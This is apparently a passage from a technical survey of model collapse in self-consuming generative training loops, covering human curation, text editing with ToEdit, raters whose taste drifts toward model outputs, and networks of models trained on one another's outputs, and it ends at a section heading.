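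The theorem does not cover the editors who move every draft a little, because an ideal correction leaves a perfect model unchanged, whereas those editors reduce its variance in the first round. Gillman and colleagues show that changes to individual outputs can together produce their correction, but their example replaces each output with a random draw from the desired mixture, which resembles completely rewriting some drafts more than adjusting all of them.

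### Corrections from a physics simulator

Gillman and colleagues consider manual correction impractical for datasets as large as those developers use, so they tested automatic corrections. They applied the simplest one to handwritten digits. Before the loop started, they sorted the training images of each numeral into 16 groups of similar images and averaged each group. They then replaced every generated digit with the nearest of these averages.

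After 50 rounds, each using a training set of 60% synthetic and 40% real images, the uncorrected model produced many illegible digits, while the corrected model produced legible ones. The corrected images contained at most 160 different pictures, so the loop depended on the real images for most of its variety.

The main experiment used a diffusion model that turns descriptions such as "crawl across the floor" into sequences of human poses. These models make physical errors, including feet that slide or sink into the ground. To correct a sequence, the researchers had a simulated body imitate it as closely as the laws of physics allowed, then trained the model on the imitation.

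They compared three ways of training over 50 rounds: real movements only, real movements plus raw outputs, and real movements plus corrected outputs. One setting used only 64 real movements and an equal number of synthetic ones. With raw outputs, the Fréchet distance and the measure of diversity diverged, and the match between movements and their descriptions did not improve. With corrected outputs, the model came close to the one trained only on real movements.

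Gillman and colleagues describe this setting as a 100% ratio of synthetic to real data, so half of the training set was still real. The theorem requires more than half to be real, so this success supports their conjecture but does not test the theorem. Correction also gave better results in further runs with other random seeds, though these runs were less stable than those with fewer synthetic movements. With 2,794 real movements and a quarter as many synthetic ones, the uncorrected loop deteriorated less and correction helped less.

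The videos showed faults that the measures had not detected. Without correction, figures floated, put a leg through the floor or drifted sideways for no reason. Models trained on few movements also produced a crawling motion for unrelated descriptions. The simulator can repair impossible movements, but it has no information about how often people crawl. It also cannot handle objects by default, so the researchers had to remove movements that involved chairs.

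For computer programs, *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) proposes running the code as the natural correction. But running a program reveals an error without repairing it, so by itself it is only a check. *SynthSentry* (2026) objects more broadly that methods that change the training loop, including correction, each assume that the developer controls the loop, knows which model generated the data, or has labels. A developer who collects unlabelled text from the web may meet none of these conditions.

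### A model that edits human text

In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) present ToEdit, a method in which a language model edits text written by people, rather than people editing the model's text.

They first trained GPT-2 for a single round on different mixtures of human and synthetic text and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity rose from 34.6 with human text alone to 38.7 with half synthetic text, 43.0 with three quarters and 128.1 with synthetic text alone. The synthetic text lacked the unusual passages found in human writing.

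Selection did not solve this problem. In a similar test with a small OLMo model, perplexity was 187 with human text and 1,606 with synthetic text. The best of four filters lowered the synthetic-text perplexity only to 738, and some raised it. One would expect this if the missing passages were not in the synthetic text to begin with.

ToEdit therefore starts with human text and changes only its most predictable parts. For each token (a word or part of a word) xᵢ, Llama-3-8B calculates P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), the probability of that token given the preceding ones. If the probability is at least 0.99, ToEdit draws a replacement from the model's eight most likely tokens. Otherwise it keeps the original. The model calculates all the probabilities in one pass through the text, so the method takes much less compute than generating new text.

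This rule may change very little. If the replacements follow the model's own probabilities, a token above the threshold stays the same at least 99% of the time. In one dataset of 4.67 million tokens, 584,103 were above the threshold, so fewer than 6,000 would be expected to change, or about one in 800 of all tokens. The example in Zhu and colleagues' paper shows heavier editing. It replaces "analyze" with "quantify" and also shortens the phrase that follows, which is impossible if each token has exactly one replacement.

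The table compares the average test scores of models trained on the original text with those of models trained on the edited text. The first row shows training from scratch, and the others show further training of an existing model.

| Model and training text | Original text | Edited text |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, general text | 32.75 | 33.11 |
| OLMo-1B, biomedicine | 38.83 | 40.89 |
| OLMo-1B, finance | 47.92 | 50.21 |
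| OLMo-1B, mathematics | 16.26 | 16.59 |
| Llama-3-8B, biomedicine | 56.04 | 56.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, finance | 71.40 | 72.24 |
| Llama-3-8B, FLAN v2 instructions | 70.18 | 70.65 |

The gains are consistent but mostly below one point, and the larger gain in biomedicine is uncertain. In a separate comparison of thresholds, the standard setting scored 38.69, slightly below the 38.83 that OLMo-1B reached with unedited text. Replacing tokens with a probability of at most 0.1 gave 35.72, which suggests that unusual words are more valuable to keep.

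Only one experiment ran for more than one round. It used a set of instruction data, and the average score rose from 69.01 without editing to 69.26 after one round and 69.39 after two. The experiment did not measure how varied the resulting model's outputs were.

### The bound on ToEdit's error

Zhu and colleagues also analyse repeated editing in linear regression. The dataset has T examples with d inputs each, and noise with variance σ². In every round, the current model replaces some of the y values with its own noisy predictions, and the rest stay as they were. If it replaced all of them every time, the expected test error after n rounds would be

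n · σ²d / (T − d − 1)

With selective editing, they state that the error never exceeds

2σ²d / (T − d − 1)

which is twice the error of the first model. With 1,101 examples, 100 inputs and σ² = 1, the first model's error is 0.1. After ten rounds it would be 1.0 if every value were replaced each time, while the stated limit for selective editing is 0.2.

The proof assumes that no value is edited twice, so each receives new noise only once, which gives the factor of 2. But the derivation omits part of the effect of earlier errors on later edits, so the factor is too low. For a large dataset with one input, if the model edits half of the values in the first round and the other half in the second, the error is 2.69 times that of the first model. If the model edits the values one by one, the error reaches about 4.4 times that of the first model. In both cases the error stays finite but exceeds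 the stated limit.

The assumption of a single edit also becomes unrealistic over many rounds. Zhu and colleagues give a second bound, which assumes that the number of edits shrinks by a constant factor each round. To support it, they report that the share of tokens above the threshold fell from 12.5% to 11.8% and then 11.1%. At that rate, the total number of selections would exceed the number of tokens in the dataset after eleven rounds, so the program would have to select some tokens more than once.

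ToEdit probably preserves diversity simply because most of the human text never changes. *Context Collapse* lists ToEdit and accept-or-reject checking as ways to keep diversity. But the result is weak evidence about what happens when people edit a model's drafts, because the text they leave unchanged comes from the model.

### People who edit drafts over several rounds

Translators have worked in real editing loops. In *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits* (Karimova, Simianer and Riezler, 2017), 29 translation students corrected a translation system's German drafts of English patent titles and abstracts. One version of the system learned from each corrected sentence before it translated the next, while the other stayed fixed. Two students edited each document, one with each version.

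When the system learned, the number of word edits needed fell from 35% of the text's length to about 30%. Keystrokes and mouse clicks fell from 73 to 61 per sentence, and the students rated the drafts 6 points higher on a 100-point scale. The drafts also came slightly closer to the professional translations in the published patents. Editing time did not change significantly.

In the later study *Incremental Adaptation of NMT for Professional Post-editors* (Domingo, García-Martínez and colleagues, 2019), experienced professionals also needed less effort with a system that learned from their edits, and translation quality improved. *Massively Multilingual Text Translation For Low-Resource Languages* describes a longer cycle for languages with little training data, in which translators correct part of a text, the system retrains on the corrections, and the translators receive a better draft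 of the rest.

These studies show that editing can improve a model, but they report effort, quality and the translators' opinions, not whether the texts become more alike. Translation is also a special case because the source text limits how much the results can vary. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies writing assistants that learn from users' corrections, where taste matters more than in translation, but its users are simulated. The theory of how human editing affects variety therefore relies on substitutes for human editors, such as physics simulators, rational users in a model and a language model that edits human text.

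A drop in editing effort is not evidence that variety has survived. In the numerical example with s = 0.2, the typical size of an edit falls by 25% as the loop settles, because the drafts move closer to the average preference, while the variance of the output falls by 89%.

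## Raters whose taste follows the model

In the loops described so far, each curator's taste stays the same. But people who see a model's outputs every day may come to like what they see, and their later choices shape the next model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie, Zhu and Zhang analyse a loop in which the model and its raters' taste change together.

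### Two linked updates

Each output x has a vector of features, φ(x), with length 1. For a picture, the entries might measure how strongly it resembles an airplane, a cat and so on. The raters' shared taste is another vector, u, with a length of at most 1. The reward is the sum of the products of matching entries:

r(x) = u · φ(x)

An output x with reward r(x) between −1 and 1 has choice weight e^(τ·r(x)), where the sharpness τ controls how decisively raters choose. At τ = 1, no output can have more than 7.4 times the choice weight of another, while at τ = 5 the limit is about 22,000 times.

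In each round, the model first changes by the usual selection update, based on the raters' current taste. The taste then moves a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs:

uₜ₊₁ = (1 − β) · uₜ + β · E[φ(x)]

where E averages over the outputs of pₜ₊₁. The same equation describes, on average, a person whose taste moves a little towards one randomly seen output per round. If β = 0, taste is fixed. If β = 0.01, the original taste still has a weight of 82% after 20 rounds.

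### Without reference data, any output can take over

Suppose the model produces only one output, x. Raters have nothing to choose between, so the model stays the same while their taste moves towards φ(x). Once their taste reaches φ(x), neither it nor the model changes. By Theorem 3.2, any output can be an end state in this way, even one the raters originally disliked.

Theorem 3.3 shows that such a state can also survive a disturbance. Because all feature vectors have length 1, raters whose taste equals φ(x) give x the highest possible reward. Let γ be the gap between that reward and the reward of the next-best output. If the taste starts within γ/4 of φ(x), the reward of x leads by at least γ/2, and x gains on every rival. This moves the average features closer to φ(x), which keeps the taste nearby. In each round, the ratio of any rival's share to the share of x shrinks at least by the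 factor

λ = 1 − (1 − e^(−τγ/2)) · (K − 1)/(e^(2τ) + K − 1)

The theorem also requires x to be dominant already. If outputs share no features, γ is 1. If τ is also 1, x must make up more than 87.5% of the first model's outputs when pools are very large, and more than 95.3% when raters choose between pairs.

A much smaller advantage can be enough. Suppose A has features (1, 0), B has features (0, 1), and the raters' initial taste is (0.6, 0.3), so they mildly prefer A. The table shows A's share for two different first models, with very large pools, τ = 1 and β = 0.2.

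| Round | A starts at 40% | A starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 25% |
| 3 | 58% | 28% |
| 5 | 67% | 24% |
| 10 | 92% | 5% |
| Long run | 100% | 0% |

If the raters' taste were fixed, A would take over from either start. Here, when A starts at 20%, it gains for three rounds, but most of what the raters see is B, and by the end of the third round they prefer B. The second column is a counterexample to the claim, in the introduction by Wei, Xie and colleagues, that any output with even a slight advantage in reward eventually dominates.

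The pool size K can decide which output wins, although they describe it as governing the speed of convergence. Their description holds close to an end state, but not from every start. If A starts at 35%, it takes over with very large pools but disappears with pairwise choice. With pairwise choice, A's share rises more slowly and peaks at 43% before the raters turn to B.

Outputs with identical features are an exception to lock-in. Suppose A comes in black and white versions and the features describe only its shape. Both versions then have the same reward, and the mix of the two does not affect the average features. Any mix is therefore an end state, so nothing pushes the model back to all black if some white versions appear. As with a fixed taste, variety can survive in traits the raters ignore.

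Lock-in also depends on the assumption that raters keep no lasting attachment to their original taste. Suppose instead that their taste moves towards a blend of the average output, with weight κ, and their original taste, with weight 1 − κ. In the example, if the model produces only B, raters will then keep preferring B only if κ is above 0.3/1.3, or about 23%.

### With enough reference data, every start leads to the same end

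Like Zhao and colleagues' proof for a fixed taste, this proof compares two copies of the loop, but here the copies may start with different tastes as well as different models. The two copies end in the same state if the reference data reduce these differences more than selection amplifies them.

Lemma 3.6 limits the amplification. Selection multiplies a difference between models by at most L_p, and turns a difference in taste into a difference between models of at most L_w times its size:

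L_p = 2e^(2τ) · (2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τ · e^(4τ)

Theorem 3.9 then guarantees a single end state, which the loop approaches from every start, if

(1 − α) · (L_p + 2L_w) < 1

For a fixed taste, the corresponding condition is (1 − α) · L_p < 1. The table shows how much synthetic data each condition allows.

| Sharpness τ | Fixed taste | Changing taste |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72% | 0.28% |
| 5 | 1 item in 970 million | 1 item in 11 billion |

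The experiments used τ = 5 and training sets of at most 10,000 items, so the theorem's limit on synthetic data would have been less than one item. Yet the loop remained stable with 10% synthetic data and, in some runs, much more. Wei, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe a worst case. The constants are also twice as large as the proof requires. Even at τ = 0, when raters choose at random and any positive α is enough, the fixed-taste condition would limit synthetic data to a sixth.

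For small pools, the same proof gives a more useful condition with tighter constants. Zhao and colleagues' argument for fixed tastes shows that selection multiplies a difference between models by at most K, so K can replace L_p. A difference in taste of size δ changes each reward by at most δ, which changes the choice from any pool by at most τδ/2 in total variation, so τ/2 can replace L_w. The condition becomes

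(1 − α) · (K + τ) < 1

With pairwise choice, this allows up to a third synthetic data at τ = 1 and a seventh at τ = 5.

For A and B, the exact threshold is easy to find when pools are very large and the reference data are an even mixture. Near an even split, and with taste matching the model's average, selection multiplies a small lead by 1 + τ/2, and mixing in reference data multiplies it by 1 − α. The loop has a single end state if the product is at most 1, which means

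α ≥ τ/(2 + τ)

This threshold is a third at τ = 1 and 71% at τ = 5. It does not depend on β. With a fixed taste and very large pools, any positive α was enough, so the threshold comes entirely from the change in taste. Below it, the outcome still depends on the starting point. For example, with τ = 1 and 10% reference data, the loop ends with A at either 91% or 9%.

### Experiments with images and news

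The image experiments used CIFAR-10 and a generator called OT-CFM. A classifier's probabilities for the ten classes served as features, and a program made the raters' choices. In each of 20 rounds, the model generated 10,000 images, the program selected 5,000, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on 5,000 images from the chosen mixture of selected and real ones. The main runs used τ = 5, very large pools and β = 0.01.

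Without reference data, simulated raters who started out preferring airplanes raised the airplanes' share from about 10% to over 95%. Raters who started out preferring cats made cats dominant instead. With half reference data, airplanes levelled off at around 50%. With 90% reference data, all ten classes stayed close to equal shares, whether the raters started out preferring airplanes or cats.

These runs hardly tested the effect of changing taste, because at β = 0.01 the raters kept most of their original preference. Raters with a fixed preference for airplanes would also have filled the model's output with airplanes. The agreement between the two starting points at 90% reference data is also weak evidence for a single end state, because a model that fit that mixture perfectly would keep every class between 9% and 19%, whatever the raters liked.

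At 50% reference data, the equations allow more than one stable end state. For ten classes that share no features and τ = 5, an even mixture is stable, but so is a mixture in which one class, which can be any of the ten, makes up about half of the output.

A run with β = 0.3 and no reference data was more informative about changing taste. The raters' taste first moved towards the even mixture the model was producing, which slowed the rise of airplanes. As airplanes became more common, their growing share moved the raters' taste back towards them.

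The loop also moved much more slowly than the formula predicts. At τ = 5, one round with a large pool should raise the share of airplanes from 10% to 94%. At τ = 1, six rounds should raise it above 95%, but the classes stayed nearly balanced for all 20 rounds. Selecting half of all candidates limits how far a round can shift the mixture, and the brief fine-tuning may not have fully fitted the model to the selected images. A second image generator, this one a diffusion model, reached about 59% airplanes after ten rounds in each of three runs, while its pictures became blurrier.

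The text experiment used GPT-2 and AG News, a collection of news texts about world events, sports, business, and science and technology. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 5,000 texts and the program selected 2,500. Without reference data, sports grew to over 90% of the output when the raters started out preferring it, and science and technology likewise came to dominate when they started out preferring that. Reference data again reduced the concentration. But GPT-2 did not match its training data closely, since it produced the categories in uneven shares even when it trained only on an even mixture of real news.

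### Buying the right reference data

If reference data determine the loop's long-run outcome, a developer can choose them to protect outputs that raters would otherwise eliminate. Wei, Xie and colleagues assign each kind of output a cost per item and set a minimum, θ, for each feature they want to preserve. They look for the cheapest reference data that keep every feature at or above its minimum in the long run.

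Solving this exactly would require calculating the end state for every possible choice. The researchers avoid this by assuming the worst about the curated data, namely that raters select only outputs with the lowest possible score on the protected feature. The minimum is then safe if

α · (average score in the reference data) + (1 − α) · (lowest score of any output) ≥ θ

For a fixed α, both this condition and the cost are linear in the amounts of each kind of reference data, so finding the lowest-cost mixture is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The researchers solve one for each of many values of α and keep the lowest-cost result. If there are L protected features, an optimal mixture needs at most L + 1 kinds of output.

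In the CIFAR-10 test, four protected classes (frogs, horses, ships and trucks) each had to keep a share of at least 8%. Images of these classes cost between 25 and 30 each, while images of airplanes and automobiles cost 1. The lowest-cost plan used 33% reference data, of which each protected class made up 24.3% and automobiles 2.6%.

| Reference data | Reference share | Cost per round | Protected classes after 20 rounds |
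|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equally | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9–7.7% |
| All classes equally | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7–11.3% |
| Chosen by linear program | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4–11.3% |

The plan met all four minimums and cost a third less than the even mixture that also met them. This case is simple enough to solve by hand. Four classes at 8% each must make up 32% of the training data, which costs 44,000 for 5,000 images, and any further reference data would only raise the cost.

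If the model fits its training data, each class keeps at least α times its share of the reference data in every round, whether or not the loop settles, so this protection does not depend on Theorem 3.9. But the plan includes no reference images of birds, cats, deer or dogs, and the equations predict that these four classes disappear if raters prefer airplanes.

The method worked less well for text. The goal was to keep world news at at least 15% of GPT-2's output. Because the model produced too little of it, the researchers raised the target in the linear program to 40%. The resulting plan used 90% reference data and cost a third more than an even mixture of the same size. World news still reached only 14.0%, compared with 12.0% for the even mixture.

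### Evidence that taste follows models

The drift equation assumes that raters' taste moves a constant fraction of the way towards the model's average output in each round. Studies of people support the direction of this movement better than they support the constant fraction. Wei, Xie and colleagues cite three such studies, two of which measured what people wrote rather than what they liked.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among heavy users of a language model than among people who wrote without one. The heavy users were as satisfied with their essays as the others but felt the essays were less in their own voice, which suggests that their sense of their own style had not followed the model. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity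 but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that short stories written with ideas from AI were more alike than stories people wrote alone. Both results raise a different problem for the theory, because human writing that shifts towards the model is no longer fixed reference data.

The third study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), did measure opinions. It had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Afterwards, 45% of those whose writing assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those without an assistant. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* also found, in two later experiments with 2,582 participants, that attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. But a survey after a single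 writing task cannot show whether such shifts build up over many rounds.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment in which people's judgments shifted gradually with repeated exposure to an AI's answers. Participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI that chose "sad" about 65% of the time, although only half of the groups were sad. The share of "sad" answers that participants gave before seeing the AI's answer rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. It reached only 55.3% when participants believed that the AI's answers came from a person. The rate of drift therefore depends on what people believe about the source, which a constant β leaves out. The task also had correct answers, so participants may have been learning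 from a source they trusted rather than acquiring a taste.

Longer studies fit the equation less well. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Hale and Summerfield, 2025) reports trials with 3,534 people, some lasting four weeks. People found an AI that moderately sought a relationship with them more appealing than one that strongly sought it, and over time their wish to continue diverged from their enjoyment. A single reward with a steady pull towards the average captures neither effect. Wei, Xie and colleagues outline versions in which the pull levels off or varies with the situation, but do not derive convergence conditions for them.

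Some preferences may also last for years. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people who had rated language models two years earlier. In blind conversations, these people preferred models trained on the group's old ratings to a generic one. People may be unaware of a model's influence on them. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, only about a third of participants whose assistant shared their view, and a fifth of those whose assistant opposed it, thought the assistant had affected their argument.

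## Several models trained on one another's selected outputs

A model's outputs can also affect its later training data through other models. For example, developers already train image-and-text models on web images with descriptions written by captioning programs. If two models learn from each other's outputs, people who curate one of them influence both. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, ask what state such a pair settles into and whether more curation still raises the reward, as it always does for an isolated model whose raters share one fixed taste.

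### A captioner and an image generator

A captioning model and an image generator can both retrain on image–caption pairs. Each training set combines real pairs, uncurated synthetic pairs, and curated synthetic pairs that users picked from pools by the Bradley–Terry rule. A fixed fraction of the synthetic pairs, curated or not, comes from the other model. The two models' users can have different rewards, and the models can retrain at the same time or in turn.

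Zhang and colleagues prove that the two models have exactly one joint end state and converge to it if the share of real data in each training set exceeds a certain threshold below 100%. In that state, each model's average reward differs from what it would be with purely real data by at most an amount proportional to the share of synthetic data in that model's training set.

The proof assumes that outputs are bounded and that small changes in inputs or parameters have limited effects on outputs and rewards. It also assumes strongly convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point and sides that curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Neural network losses are not strongly convex, so the theorem does not cover the image generators in the paper's experiments.

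A second theorem gives a more explicit condition. Suppose the current pair of models moves by one unit in parameter space. Let a be the furthest that the captioner's next version can move in response, and b the same for the image generator. The pair converges, whatever the order of updates, if

(2a + b)/(1 − a), (a + 2b)/(1 − b) and a + b are all below 1

When a and b are equal, both must be below 1/4. If the models always retrain at the same time, a + b < 1 is enough. Real data lower a and b because the data stay the same when the models change.

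### How more curation can lower the reward

Suppose the captioner's developer adds curated captions and leaves the amount of other data unchanged. The new captions change the captioner directly. They also change the image generator, which learns from them, and the generator's new images then change the captioner again. The long-run effect is the sum of the direct change and all the later ones. It can be negative because the direct change is itself harmful, since the added data come partly from the image generator, or because the feedback outweighs a direct gain.

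An invented example shows how feedback can do this. Users reward captions only for accuracy, but the accurate captions in their pools also tend to be vivid, so extra curation raises accuracy by 1 point and vividness by 2. Training on vivid captions makes the image generator exaggerate, and training on its pictures lowers the captioner's accuracy by 0.8 points for each point of vividness. The captioner first gains 1 point of accuracy, then loses 1.6, and ends 0.6 points less accurate than before the extra curation.

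In symbols, let h be the curated share of the captioner's data, and let J₁ and J₂ be the long-run average rewards of the captioner and the image generator. The vector d is the direction in which the curated data alone would move the captioner's parameters. The vectors g₁ and g₂ are the directions that would raise J₁ and J₂ fastest. Zhang and colleagues prove that

dJ₁/dh = g₁ · (S₁d) / (1 − h)

dJ₂/dh = g₂ · (S₂Bd) / (1 − h)

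The matrix B converts a change in the captioner into a change in the image generator, and S₁ and S₂ add the effects of feedback. In the example, S₁d = d + Md + M²d + …, where M is the effect of one trip through the image generator and back. The direct effect d is (1, 2), Md is (−1.6, 0) and the later terms are zero, so S₁d = (−0.6, 2). The reward depends only on the first entry, which is negative, so the reward falls.

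More curation is guaranteed to help the captioner if the angle between d and g₁ is small enough. The paper's guarantee never covers angles above 45 degrees, and strong feedback lowers that limit.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the reversal with their own captioner and image generator, but those two models would never reach the end state in the calculation, because one combination of features changes sign and grows by 64% on every trip around the loop. In linear examples of this kind, the explicit convergence condition limits the effect of one trip to 1/16 of the original push, and of all trips together to 1/15, so feedback could reverse the result only if d were already almost perpendicular to g₁. The invented example converges without meeting this condition, which is stricter than necessary.

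The paper also includes a simulation that does converge, with two Gaussian models of 24 parameters each. Extra curation of one model raised its own reward under both weak and strong coupling. It raised the other model's reward under weak coupling but lowered it under strong coupling, even though the curated data initially pushed the other model in a direction its users liked. These results support the claim that curating one model can harm the other better than the claim that curation can backfire on the curated model.

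### Warm and cool images

For the image experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained two diffusion models on CIFAR-10. A program made the users' choices, preferring warm colours (red to yellow) for one model and cool colours (cyan to blue) for the other. Each training set held 8,000 images, half real and half curated. In a second run of each setting, the warm model received 2,000 more curated images per round, which raised its curated share to 60%. The researchers compared the rewards after 54 rounds.

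In one setting, the warm model and the cool model both took all their curated images from the warm model. The extra curation raised the warm model's reward and lowered that of the cool model, whose pictures turned warm. The warm model's users affected the cool model much as hostile raters would, though they intended no harm.

The warm model's reward also rose in the other settings where at most 30% of its curated images came from the cool model. In a setting where the share was higher, the extra curation lowered the warm model's reward and raised the cool model's.

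When 70% of the warm model's curated images came from the cool model, and 80% of the cool model's came from the warm one, both rewards stayed low and the extra curation made little difference. The outputs' colours oscillated before settling close to those of real photographs. Zhang and colleagues explain that neither model could steadily supply images that the other's users liked.

A simplified calculation, not taken from the paper, reproduces these patterns. Give real images a tone of 0, warm images positive tones and cool images negative ones. Suppose each model's own users always pick images one unit closer to their taste than that model's average. If W and C are the average tones of the warm and cool models, they settle where

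W = h · [(1 − c)(W + 1) + c(C − 1)]

C = ½ · [(1 − e)(C − 1) + e(W + 1)]

Here h is the curated share of the warm model's data, c is the fraction of its curated images that come from the cool model, and e is the fraction of the cool model's curated images that come from the warm model. The table shows what happens when h rises from 50% to 60%. The third row is an invented case in which the warm model depends heavily on the cool one, and the other rows use fractions from the experiment.

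| c / e | Warm model's tone | Cool model's tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% / 100% | 1.00 → 1.50 | 1.00 → 1.25 |
| 20% / 30% | 0.47 → 0.66 | −0.20 → −0.16 |
| 50% / 10% | −0.25 → −0.32 | −0.75 → −0.76 |
| 70% / 80% | −0.12 → −0.16 | 0.28 → 0.26 |

If the cool model learns nothing from the warm one (e = 0), extra curation makes the warm model warmer when c is below one third and cooler when c is above it. Above one third, adding curated data mostly adds more of what the other model's users like. In the last setting, with h at 50%, the calculated gap between the two tones oscillates around its final value. Each round, its difference from that value changes sign and shrinks to a quarter of its previous size.

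The easiest way to earn a high reward was to fill the image with a single colour, so a higher reward did not mean a better picture. In several settings, many outputs became blurred, nearly uniform patches with no recognisable object. Zhang and colleagues present the experiment as a stress test. It shows that more curation does not always raise the reward, but not how often curation fails to raise it in practice.

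A developer may also fail to notice another model's influence. Suppose users of one model favour brightly coloured flowers, and a developer who wants cool-toned images trains a new model on the first model's pictures. If the developer never tests the new model on flowers, its measured reward may hardly change. Zhang and colleagues call this preference domain mismatch.

### Larger networks without curators

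Two other papers study networks of any size, but without human curation. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) analyses a loop in which each model trains on its own real data and on a weighted mixture of raw outputs from models in the network.

The stability analysis assumes that an end state exists and tests whether the models return to it after a small disturbance. Each connection between models multiplies a disturbance by a factor that depends on how much synthetic data the receiving model uses and how strongly it reacts. Stability is guaranteed only if the product of these factors is below 1 around every closed circuit, so one circuit with a product of 1 or more removes the guarantee for the whole network.

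Connections also make models more alike. Wei and colleagues measure the variance between the models' average outputs. If all exchanges are symmetric and every fit is perfect, this variance is at most

(variance between the models' real datasets) / (1 + λμ)²

where λ is again the ratio of synthetic to real data, and μ is small when the network splits into weakly connected groups. Take four models that each use half real data (λ = 1). If each draws equally on the other three, μ is 4/3 and at most 18% of the original variance remains. If they form two pairs, and each model takes 90% of its synthetic data from its partner and 10% from one model in the other pair, μ is 0.2 and the limit is 69%.

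This measure does not capture variety within a single model, which may even grow. For example, a model whose own data show only cats and deer can learn to draw frogs by training on other models' outputs.

In experiments with four CIFAR-10 generators trained on different real data, denser connections and larger synthetic shares generally made the models become similar faster. Isolated models stayed different, partly because they deteriorated in different ways. When all four trained on the same real data, more synthetic data made the images worse in every network. Shorter circuits reduced the damage in this test but sped it up in a test with Gaussian clusters, so circuit length alone does not predict stability.

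Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, study error instead of diversity. They call a model collapsed if its error grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. A stable source is natural data or a model that no longer retrains. For linear regression and a broad class of other estimators, they prove that a model collapses if no stable source feeds into it, directly or through other models. Every model that learns from such a model, directly or through others, also collapses. All remaining models avoid collapse, even those that train only on synthetic data.

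A model can therefore collapse even if most of its data are natural, though this may take a long time. Suppose a model estimates an average from 90% natural data and 10% outputs of another, unstable model, whose error variance grows by V per round. The first model's error variance then grows by only 0.1²V, or 1% of V, per round. If it would be V with natural data alone, it takes 100 rounds to double.

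The rule concerns random error and does not protect against a curator's taste. In the image experiment, the cool model turned warm even though half of its data were real.

One extra connection can make a whole network of models collapse. Wu and colleagues compare two networks in which one model passes its outputs to four others. In the first, that model never retrains, so it remains a stable source and no model collapses. In the second, it also trains on outputs from one of the four, and all five models collapse, even though one of them also receives natural data. In simulations with linear regression, logistic regression and a non-convex model, errors in the first network stayed below 5 times the benchmark. Errors in the second exceeded 10 times the benchmark after a few rounds, and the largest passed 80 times the benchmark after 50 rounds. Image generators trained on handwritten digits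 and on CIFAR-10 showed the same contrast in picture quality.

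## What has been tested with language models and real people

In most simulations of curated loops, a formula or a classifier chooses among the outputs of a small image model. The experiments with SmolLM2 and GPT-2 used text, but programs also made those choices. The theory predicts that the average reward rises and that the reward variance eventually falls. Testing both predictions on people would require live raters, several rounds of retraining and a record of how much the raters like each output. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, but separate studies cover parts of it, including what real raters reward.

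### Do people reward familiar text?

In the theory, variety can survive among outputs that raters like equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (*Verbalized Sampling*, 2025) tested whether people break such ties in favour of familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated language models' answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same request and had equal correctness ratings.

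They measured familiarity with a base model, a language model that has only learned to predict text. For each answer x, they calculated ℓ(x), the average log-probability per token. They then fitted the reward

r(x) = u(x) + b · ℓ(x)

where u(x) is the answer's true usefulness and b is the strength of the preference for familiar text. The estimate of b was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A lead of one standard deviation in familiarity multiplied an answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 to 1.47, which turns an even contest into one that the more familiar answer wins 59% or 60% of the time.

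Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, so part of this effect may reflect real differences in quality. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was also the more familiar one in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets had no separate correctness ratings, so answers could not be matched for correctness, and because one dataset was annotated by GPT-4 rather than by people.

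Even a modest bias compounds over repeated rounds of a loop. Suppose a model tells two equally good jokes equally often, and raters give the more familiar one 1.42 times the weight of the other when choosing. If they choose from very large pools of outputs, the familiar joke makes up 85% of the model's output after five rounds and 97% after ten. If they choose between two outputs at a time, it makes up 71% after five rounds and 86% after ten.

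Zhang and colleagues also derive the effect on a model trained by RLHF. With a penalty of strength β, the result is proportional to

p_base(x)^(1 + b/β) · e^(u(x)/β)

so any positive b makes common answers more common. But this formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while they measured b per token. For answers of 100 tokens, the matching value of b is 0.0057 instead of 0.57. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06 and not 6.7. Their data support the direction of the effect better than they support such extreme sharpening.

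A model may also retain more variety than its ordinary answers show. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers, each with a probability, instead of just one, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. This recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. In a self-consuming loop, however, only the answers that people request can reach the next training set.

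### Language models retrained over several rounds

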